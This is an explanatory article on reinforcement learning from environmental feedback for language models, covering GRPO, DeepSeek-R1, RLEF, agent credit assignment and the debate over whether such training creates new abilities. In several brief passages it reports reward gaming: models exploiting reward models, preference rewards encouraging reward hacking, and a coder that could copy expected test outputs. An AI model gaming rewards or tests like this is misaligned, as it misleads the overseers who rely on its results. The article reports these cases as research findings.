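| Effect of an action | The rules determine it exactly | Lean computes it exactly | It varies from person to person |
| Success | A win | A proof that Lean accepts | Some combination of sleep, heart rate and other measures |
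| Supply of tasks | Self-play from one position | Statements translated from human problems | Users with different goals |
| Time to a result | Seconds | Minutes to days | Weeks to months |

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents trained in simulation did not carry their success over to reality, where problems are open-ended and rewards seem poorly defined. They say this is why researchers largely abandoned the approach in favor of language models, which learned a much wider range of tasks from human text. But they argue that the two approaches can now be combined. Language models provide the breadth that game-playing agents lacked and can already use computers and other tools. Reinforcement learning would restore the ability to discover things that people do not know.

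They also deny that rewards are scarce, since the world is full of measurable quantities, such as costs, error rates, crop yields and profits. They suggest using a neural network to select and combine these signals into a goal that suits a user's request. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The network would adjust over time based on the user's satisfaction, so a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of automatic learning.

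This is a plausible design, but AlphaZero and AlphaProof provide little evidence for it. Both had a fixed definition of success that was also the real goal. Resting heart rate is a real measurement, but it is only a proxy for health, and an agent could improve it while harming something nobody measured. Karpathy's objection to reward models can therefore also apply to measured outcomes.

Some environments provide useful information even without a reward. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) gives the example of an agent that learns to book flights. At each step of an expert's demonstration, the agent also tries its own actions and learns from the resulting error messages and page changes. This makes more of the environment useful for training, although the agent still needs the expert's examples to start.

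The speed of feedback is harder to change. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a new drug would still need real-world trials, however quickly an agent designed it. Simulators could provide faster results, but Sutton doubts that they can replace real-world experience. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a Sequoia Capital interview about his new company, Oak Lab, he and his co-founder Khurram Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so agents must keep learning as they act. If they are right, agents can still learn from outcomes as AlphaZero did, but its speed is a poor guide to how fast they will learn outside games.

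Silver described the move to experience as "inevitable" in the abstract of a November 2025 talk, *The Era of Experience*. He has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. The company raised $1.1 billion in its first large funding round, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026).

The reply works best for tasks such as programming, where a computer can run the result within seconds and tests cover much of what the user wants. It works less well for Karpathy's example of a joke, where the relevant consequence is people laughing or clicking "like".

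## How a language model learns from environmental feedback

Most training of language models on environmental feedback has used math and programming problems, because a computer can check the results in seconds. Developers now use much the same procedure to train models to give short answers, revise code after a failed test, and work as agents on a software project for a hundred steps or more.

### One training step

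A training step starts with a batch of tasks. The model produces several rollouts for each task, choosing its tokens partly at random so that the rollouts differ. A program checks each rollout and returns a reward, such as 1 if the generated code passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. The training software converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the rollout did than expected, and then updates the model's parameters.

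In PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, the network that predicts scores is usually about as large as the model in training, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without it. The expected score is simply the average reward of all the attempts at the same task:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

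*A_i* is the advantage of attempt *i*, *r_i* is its reward, and *G* is the number of attempts in the group. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all tasks on a common scale.

Suppose a model tries a programming task eight times and two of the programs pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or −0.58. The rarer result always gets the larger weight, so if seven of the eight had passed, each pass would get only +0.38 and the single failure would get −2.65.

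The algorithm then calculates a term *J_i,t* for each token. The update maximises the average of these terms, taken first over each attempt's tokens, then over the attempts in each group and the tasks in the batch:

$$J_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}$$

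Here *q* is the task, *o_i* is one attempt, and *o_i,t* is its token at position *t*. The ratio ρ compares the token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the attempt, so it starts at 1. The objective favors raising ρ for every token in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowering it if the advantage is negative. The "clip" function limits the change, as in PPO. With ε at 0.2 and an advantage of +1.73, raising ρ from 1 to 1.2 adds 0.35 to a token's term, and raising it further adds nothing. The last term is the usual KL penalty, with strength β.

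GRPO's main advantage over PPO seems to be that it needs fewer computing resources and is easier to use. When DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual settings but nearly as well once the researchers had tuned it.

### Tasks that teach nothing

If all eight programs pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The attempts then contribute nothing to the update, because the algorithm learns only from differences in reward within a group, though the KL penalty may still change the model.

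If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *G* attempts get the same result, and so give no signal, is *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) uses this formula to show how much effort hard tasks can waste. With eight attempts, a task that the model solves 10 per cent of the time gives no signal in 43 per cent of groups, and one that it solves 5 per cent of the time gives none in 66 per cent. If the model solves the task half the time, the figure is below 1 per cent.

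Röpke and colleagues score a problem's "learnability" as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's probability of solving it. This is the variance of a pass-or-fail reward. It peaks at 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and drops to about 0.05 when it succeeds once in twenty attempts. Their system repeatedly rewrites its mathematics problems during training and keeps the versions with the highest learnability.

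Most developers use simpler filters. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes a rule from DAPO, a variant of GRPO, that keeps a group only if it contains at least one correct and one incorrect answer. *SWE-Universe* (2026), which trained models to repair software, tested the tasks on the starting model and removed those that were too easy or too hard. Filtering in advance saves compute, but it can discard tasks that would become useful as the model improves.

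### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known demonstration of this kind of training is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter base model that uses 37 billion parameters per token. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried. People often leave out the checking and second thoughts that led them to an answer. The researchers prompted the model only to give its reasoning and then its answer, each in its own pair of tags.

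The rewards came from simple rules. The model received one reward for a correct answer or a working program, and another for putting its reasoning between the right tags. The team did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that a model learns to exploit them during long training.

Each update used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. The 10,400 updates used about 5.3 million attempts in total, roughly 20 times the number of answers InstructGPT produced during its reinforcement learning. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. When the researchers took the most common of several answers to each problem, accuracy reached 86.7 per cent. Both results are well above the average competitor's.

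DeepSeek-V3, an assistant the company trained from the same base model with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, scored 39.2 per cent on the same test. The two models differed in their training data and compute as well as their rewards, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap in scores. Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the gain. The mathematics problems used in reinforcement learning came from competitions before 2023, and R1-Zero also scored 88.1 per cent on a Chinese competition held after the cutoff date of the base model's training data.

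The gains were largest on hard problems. On MATH, a benchmark with five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the easiest three levels soon reached 90 to 95 per cent and stayed there. On the hardest level, it rose from about 55 to 90 per cent during training.

R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer, although no reward depended on length. The model learned to write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning, in which it checked results and tried other approaches. Attempts that included these steps probably reached the right answer more often, and GRPO then reinforced everything in them. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation.

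Guo and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in the model's answers, and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. Longer answers alone would raise this count. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training and became common after about 8,000 updates. At update 8,200, the researchers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped, so some of the late change was due to their settings. The base model's pretraining data also contained plenty of worked reasoning, including web pages with answers from OpenAI's models, so the model may have learned these habits there.

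R1-Zero was a poor assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an answer. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows explicit formatting instructions, it scored 46.6 per cent, compared with 86.1 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. None of its rewards had depended on whether its reasoning was readable or whether it followed a user's instructions, except instructions about the tags.

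### From R1-Zero to R1

To make DeepSeek-R1, the team went back to the base model and combined environmental rewards with supervised examples and preferences. They first collected correct, readable solutions from R1-Zero. Annotators rewrote some in a more natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. The team then trained the base model on several thousand of these examples.

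The team then ran a round of reinforcement learning with the same rule-based rewards and another for the share of words in the right language. They used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 pieces of correct reasoning. They added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole collection.

In the last round of reinforcement learning, the team still used rules to score reasoning tasks, and used reward models to score general requests. The reward model for helpfulness learned from 66,000 pairs of answers, but DeepSeek-V3 chose the better answer in each pair, so humans influenced this reward model indirectly. Another reward model learned from answers labelled safe or unsafe. The team used preference rewards in only the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because training with them for longer encouraged reward hacking.

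The table shows scores after each stage. Codeforces is a programming competition site that rates its contestants, and AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge which of two answers is better.

| Test | R1-Zero | Base model after a few thousand examples | After first reinforcement learning | Base model after 800,000 examples | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
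| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

The first round of reinforcement learning raised the AIME score by 15 points and left IF-Eval almost unchanged. The last round raised AlpacaEval by more than 25 points and AIME by less than 2. The largest gains in reasoning evidently came from rule-based rewards, and the largest gains in how much a judge liked the answers came from preference rewards. The last round also raised the Codeforces rating by 283 points, so it improved more than preference scores.

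Training the base model to copy a few thousand cleaned-up solutions also worked surprisingly well, raising its AIME score from 15.6 to 59.0 per cent. Reinforcement learning had produced the original solutions, so this result shows that a model can pass on what it has learned with little data, not that supervised training could have replaced reinforcement learning.

The extra stages lowered some scores. R1 scored about 4 points below R1-Zero on GPQA and 9 points below it on the Chinese mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, which Guo and colleagues value at $202,000. The two models together cost $294,000, excluding pretraining.

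### Revising code after a failed test

R1-Zero received a reward only after finishing an answer. An environment can also provide information during an attempt, while the model can still act on it. In *RLEF* (reinforcement learning from execution feedback), Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained models to use this information.

The researchers started with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, and trained them on more than 12,000 competitive programming problems. The model writes a program, and the computer runs it on a few public tests. If any test fails, the model sees the error messages and tries again, up to three attempts in all. The final program must also pass a set of private tests. Without them, the model could pass by copying the expected outputs from the feedback into its next program.

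The reward is +1 if the final program passes every test and −1 if it fails any. A response without valid code receives a penalty of 0.2 points. Gehring and colleagues used PPO rather than GRPO. At the start of each response, a network predicts the final result.

The table shows the share of 165 unseen problems that the models solved with three programs per problem. For independent attempts, the model wrote all three programs without seeing any test results.

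| Model | Independent attempts | Revising after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, before training | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| 8 billion parameters, after training | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| 70 billion parameters, before training | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| 70 billion parameters, after training | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before training, both models gained almost nothing from feedback and often resubmitted the same program despite the error messages. The smaller model's whole gain came from learning to revise, since its independent attempts got slightly worse. The larger model improved at both revising and independent attempts.

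Gehring and colleagues tested whether the trained models used the feedback by replacing it with results from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. The models then repaired far fewer of their programs. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful conversations produced by the 70-billion-parameter model, but this did not improve results on the unseen problems.

The 70-billion-parameter model needed far fewer samples than earlier systems. AlphaCodium, a hand-designed procedure that has GPT-4 plan, test and repair its programs, solved 29 per cent of the same problems when it could submit five solutions chosen from 100 samples. The trained Llama solved 40.1 per cent with one submission and at most three samples. Before this training, Llama already solved about 27 per cent with three samples, so much of the reduction came from the starting model.

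Training helped less when the models could write 100 programs for each problem and submit ten. The larger model's score rose only from 50.3 to 54.5 per cent. Gehring and colleagues think that reinforcement learning had made its programs less varied. Training may also have helped mostly by making the model better at finding, within three attempts, solutions that it could already have found in a hundred.

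### Agents that act over many steps

An agent repeats the cycle of acting and observing many more times. In a terminal, it types a command and reads the output. In a browser, it clicks or types and receives the changed page. In a software project, it searches the files, edits them and runs the tests. The reward still usually depends on the final result, such as whether the bug is fixed. The update applies only to the tokens the model wrote, so the model does not learn to imitate the output of its tools.

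Such rollouts take a lot of time and computation. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes a set-up for repairing software in which agents took an average of 64 turns and used 131,000 tokens. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) allowed up to 200 turns and ran 64 attempts at each of 16 tasks in every batch, or 1,024 complete attempts. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software projects for R1, partly because evaluating each attempt took too long. R1 resolved only 49.2 per cent of the real bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.0 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.

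Long rollouts also make it harder to tell which actions led to the result, a problem called credit assignment. GRPO avoids it by giving every token in an attempt the same advantage, which *How Much, Then Where* (2026) describes as "broadcasting one trajectory advantage across every turn and token". If an agent fails a task because it deleted the wrong file on its third turn, but made no mistakes in the next sixty, the update discourages all sixty-three turns equally.

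The method can still work because errors of this kind partly cancel out over many attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds 40 per cent of the time when it reads the error log first and 20 per cent when it does not, and that it reads the log in half its attempts. Over a large group, each success gets an advantage of +1.53 and each failure −0.65, but the attempts in which the agent read the log average only +0.22. Training will eventually encourage reading the log, but in a group of eight attempts, chance can easily hide such a small difference. Every other action that affects the result adds noise.

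Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, measured how often training encouraged or discouraged the wrong steps in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent finds and moves objects. Early in training, about 22 per cent of the steps in failed attempts had brought the agent closer to its goal, but training discouraged them. About 65 per cent of the steps in successful attempts had not helped, but training encouraged them.

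Their method, GraphGPO, combines all attempts at a task into a map. Each situation that the agent encountered is a point on the map, and each action is an arrow to the next situation. The algorithm finds the shortest known route from every point to the goal, even if the route joins parts of different attempts. It then scores an action by this formula:

$$R(s,a,s')=r_{\mathrm{succ}}\;\omega^{\,d(s')+c(s,a)}$$

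Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the action, *s′* is the next situation, and *d*(*s′*) is the distance from *s′* to the goal. The cost of the action is *c*, the reward for success is *r*_succ, and ω is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the score of longer routes. With ω at 0.9, a success reward of 1 and a cost of 1 per action, an action that leaves the agent one step from the goal scores 0.81, and one that leaves it three steps away scores 0.66. The algorithm compares only actions taken from the same situation, so a good move in a failed attempt can have a positive advantage.

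This method works when different attempts pass through identical situations, as they often do in a small simulated house. If a situation occurs only once, its graph-based advantage is zero and the update relies on the attempt's overall result. Agents editing a large program rarely produce exactly the same files and history twice, so the method may help them much less.

A more direct way to measure an action's effect is to return to the moment before it, try a different action and compare the results. Zhang shows that the average difference is an unbiased estimate of the effect if the agent continues in the same way afterwards and the whole environment can be restored, including anything the agent could not see. Without such a comparison, it may be impossible to tell from the records even whether an action helped or hurt. For example, an agent might restart a server whenever it is down, leave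 it alone whenever it is up, and succeed every time. If the log does not record the server's condition, it does not show what restarting achieved. Zhang counts 56 methods of credit assignment for language models published between January 2024 and July 2026, so researchers are still far from agreeing on one.

### A training run from 2026

Mehta and colleagues gave every token in an attempt the same advantage but used a more informative reward. In October 2026, they reported training Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight coding model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model has a trillion parameters, with 32 billion active for each token, and could already work as an agent. They trained a small set of additional parameters and left the original ones unchanged, using no supervised examples and no KL penalty.

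Experts wrote the 1,700 tasks. In 1,000 of them, the agent had to change a real software repository, and in the other 700, it had to produce something in a terminal. The agent never saw the tests for the requested work. Each update cycle used eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, and the run went through the full set of tasks about once.

The reward was the fraction of the requested checks that passed, or zero if the attempt broke anything that had worked before. An attempt that met 3 of 12 checks scored 0.25, while one that met all 12 but failed one of 100 existing tests scored zero. Partial credit lets the model learn from tasks that it never completes. If four attempts meet 3 checks and four meet 9, their advantages are −1 and +1, whereas with a pass-or-fail reward all eight advantages would be zero.

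The model's score rose on all six benchmarks that the team tried.

| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing issues in repositories) | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE (adding features to repositories) | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 (harder command-line work) | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
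| Terminal-Bench 4 (a revision of version 3) | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon (building complete systems over hours) | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The last three benchmarks and DeepSWE came out after the team had collected its training tasks, so the model could not have trained on their questions during this run. Two of the six also used agent software that the model had not used in training. The combined gain is statistically significant, but some of the individual results are uncertain. On SWE-Marathon, the model rose 20 points by solving five tasks instead of one. On Terminal-Bench 3, the researchers left out eight runs of the trained model that failed for technical reasons. Counting those as failures would lower the model's score to 10.8 per cent.

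All three researchers work for Surge AI, the company that built the training tasks. They tested the trained model only once on each benchmark. The original model's scores on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 came from public leaderboards. Using the leaderboard score made the gain on DeepSWE look smaller, because the original model scored lower in the team's own test, at 26.5 per cent.

Other groups have found gains of a similar size with smaller models. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 3,606 repository tasks and raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 47.4 to 62.0 per cent. *SWE-Universe* reports a rise from about 32 to 42.0 per cent for a 30-billion-parameter model on a multilingual version of the benchmark. The 42.0 is the highest score during training, and choosing the highest score tends to overstate the result. Mehta and colleagues avoided this by deciding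 in advance to use the final version of their model.

On DeepSWE, the original model's failed attempts had usually come close, and the median one passed 86 per cent of the tests for the new feature. In one task with 20 requirements, the original model built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, and so failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put each function in the specified place and passed all 137. Its median number of steps on DeepSWE was also lower, at 98 compared with 150 before training. The researchers chose their detailed examples from tasks that only the trained model had solved, so the examples cannot show how often such improvements occurred. But the near misses support their view that the model already had most of the technical knowledge and learned to finish the work.

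## Whether environmental feedback creates new abilities

Before training, Surge AI's coding agent came close to completing many of its tasks, so reinforcement learning may have made it more reliable without extending what it could do. Researchers disagree about whether this is true of environmental training in general. Some think training on checked outcomes lets a model solve problems that it could not solve before. Others think it only reduces the number of attempts a model needs to solve problems it could already solve, much as human feedback made GPT-3's abilities easier to reach. If the second view is right, further training of this kind would add nothing once a model reliably solves everything its base model could solve occasionally.

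### Counting problems solved in many attempts

Both views predict that a trained model will do better on its first attempt, so researchers compare the base and trained models using pass@k with *k* in the hundreds or thousands. Suppose a base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each problem in a set on each attempt. It solves 2 per cent of them with one attempt each and about 87 per cent with 100. Suppose the trained model always solves 60 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest. It scores 60 per cent at every *k*, and the base model overtakes it when *k* reaches 46.

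Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared open models trained with verifiable rewards to the models that training started from, mostly Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

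They also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training on 2,000 competition problems. The table shows its scores on 821 problems from the same collection that it had not trained on.

| Updates | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain came in the first 150 updates, and most of the loss came later.

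Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved, because totals alone would not show whether the trained model solved problems that the starting model had missed. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a set of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had missed.

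The trained model falls behind partly because its answers are less varied. When the researchers made it choose tokens more randomly, to match the base model's variety, it improved slightly but still trailed the base model at large *k*.

Fine-tuning on another model's solutions can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, was trained to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and then scored clearly above its base model however many attempts each had. R1 has nearly 100 times as many parameters, so its solutions may have contained methods that the smaller model would almost never have produced on its own. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and suggested that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities.

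### Lucky guesses

A model is more likely to reach a correct answer by accident if it makes more attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random from that range would get about 64 per cent of the problems right at least once if it made 1,024 attempts at each.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved less than 5 per cent of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, it did so for five of the six problems they could judge.

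Reading solutions is not a perfect check either. One of the two base-model solutions printed as correct contains two arithmetic mistakes that cancel. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four kinds of object. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It later subtracts 805 instead of 905, and so arrives at the right answer, 73.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that flawed solutions of this kind explain why base models seem to catch up. They count an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. Qwen2.5-32B caught up with a model trained from it on verifiable rewards when only answers were checked, but under the stricter measure the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts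 up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because the contest took place after the base model's training data ended.

The reward in this training depended only on the final answer, so Wen and colleagues also had to explain why the reasoning improved. Let *p* be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer, and β the same chance for flawed reasoning. With many attempts in each group, the average advantages under GRPO approach

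$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{sound}]=\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad \mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{flawed}]=\frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If 30 per cent of attempts are sound, and sound and flawed reasoning succeed 90 and 20 per cent of the time, the average advantages are +1.00 and −0.43. Training then makes sound reasoning more common, even though the checker never examines it. But the mechanism needs some sound attempts to begin with, so it fits either view of where the ability came from.

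The stricter measure also depends on its judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that checked each solution several times. The judge had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions and may have been more likely to approve similar reasoning. The trained model's advantage was less apparent on easier benchmarks and absent on the one with many physics problems.

Guessing cannot explain Yue and colleagues' programming results, because a program almost never passes a full set of tests by luck. But the evidence from programming is mixed. Wen and colleagues cite Nvidia's AceReason-Nemotron, a model that kept its lead over its starting model on a recent programming benchmark.

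### Problems the starting model never solved

*ProRL* (2025), another Nvidia study, tested the idea that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of task. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for longer and on a wider range of problems, including unfamiliar kinds of reasoning. On some tasks, the starting model failed however many attempts it made, while the trained model succeeded every time. Faster searching is a poor explanation for so large a change. But as Wen and colleagues note, *ProRL* also acknowledges a loss in the range of problems solved, as measured by pass@k.

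Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain how one training run can raise a model's first-attempt accuracy while lowering its pass@256, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each problem in every pass through the set. A model that succeeds once in eight attempts would almost certainly succeed within 256, so further training on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256. The extra training still makes the model's answers less varied, which can lower its chance of solving other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the set, first-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

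The team then tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems no longer were, so the total fell despite the new successes. The base model may already have had a small chance of solving some of the newly solved problems, since a model with a 1 in 500 chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 60 per cent of the time.

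A second experiment answers this objection better. The team updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's score on the harder benchmarks. Under GRPO, the model would have learned nothing from these problems, but this training gave each failed attempt a fixed penalty. Making the failed attempts less likely left more probability for other answers, including correct ones.

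Their final method, which concentrates on rarely solved problems, solved 19 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems at least once in 256 attempts. The base model solved 16, and a model trained with GRPO solved 14. On three other benchmarks, the method scored within half a point of the base model. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve, but the gain is small, and the experiments used only 7-billion-parameter models. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, another study from 2026, found that most of its method's advantage came from keeping problems that the base model could sometimes solve.

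*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how improving old skills can produce new results. A long solution works only if every step is right, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. A model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises each step to 95 per cent, the model solves the problem 36 per cent of the time. It has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem it could not have solved in any practical number of attempts. On this account, there is no fixed limit to the problems a model can learn to solve, as long as it can practise the steps on easier ones.

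The account also suggests that results should depend on task difficulty. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise concludes that training sharpens what the base model already does well and may produce new behaviour on problems near the limit of its ability.

Studies of models' internal activity have not settled whether environmental feedback creates new abilities. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 features, or patterns of internal activity, that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which outputs a model favoured but did not reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors. The studies examined different things, so both results could be right.

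### Rewards with no information in them

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues tested how much the reward mattered by replacing it with worse ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The most common of the model's own 64 answers | 27.1 points |
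| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

With random rewards, Qwen made nearly three quarters of the gain it made with correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so that share of the gain did not depend on the model learning this. Llama and OLMo models, however, improved little or got worse with random rewards. Even for Qwen, correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the model's training data.

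Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping of probability increases above about 20 per cent. A token with a probability of 90 per cent cannot rise that far, so clipping never affects it, whereas a rare token soon reaches the limit. Over many random updates, this can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tended to write Python code in its reasoning without running it. Before training, 65 per cent of its answers contained code, and these were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. After training, over 90 per cent contained code. However, if the accuracy of each kind of answer had not changed, a rise to 90 per cent would have added only about 8 of the 21 points.

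*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) investigated another possible cause, leaked test questions. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without leaked questions, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group of researchers considers the clipping effect too small to matter and reports gains from random rewards in some non-Qwen models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and describes it as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

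The prompt may have an effect of its own. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the questions came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The researchers conclude that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour, which random updates then sometimes reinforce.

Part of the apparent gain may also come from a starting score that was measured too low. Shao and colleagues measured 49.4 per cent for the untrained model, but Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a commentary on the paper, notes that the true figure may be 64.3 per cent. Chen and colleagues got 64.5 per cent when they accepted a correct answer in any box. If 64.3 per cent is right, the coin toss added 6.5 points and correct rewards added 14.2. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model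 should at least beat what ordinary prompting achieves without training before anyone claims that its reasoning has improved.

A gain on Qwen alone is therefore weak evidence that a particular reward works. The evidence in the pass@k dispute has the same weakness. Wen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues drew their main conclusions from Qwen models. Yue and colleagues drew most of theirs from Qwen models too, but also tested a Llama model.

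### Proofs of long-open problems

The mathematical results of 2026 look like much stronger evidence of new ability. In October, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. A proof checker has certified the proof. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had only begun trying to understand the new proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found much of the Unique Games proof unclear.

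In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The formal proof is 17.4 million lines long, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. Under this conjecture, any circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent, a quantity similar to a matrix's determinant, must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the lower bounds on the circuit's size as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) *n*)) for Anthropic's proof and exp(Ω(log^(5/4) *n*)) for OpenAI's.

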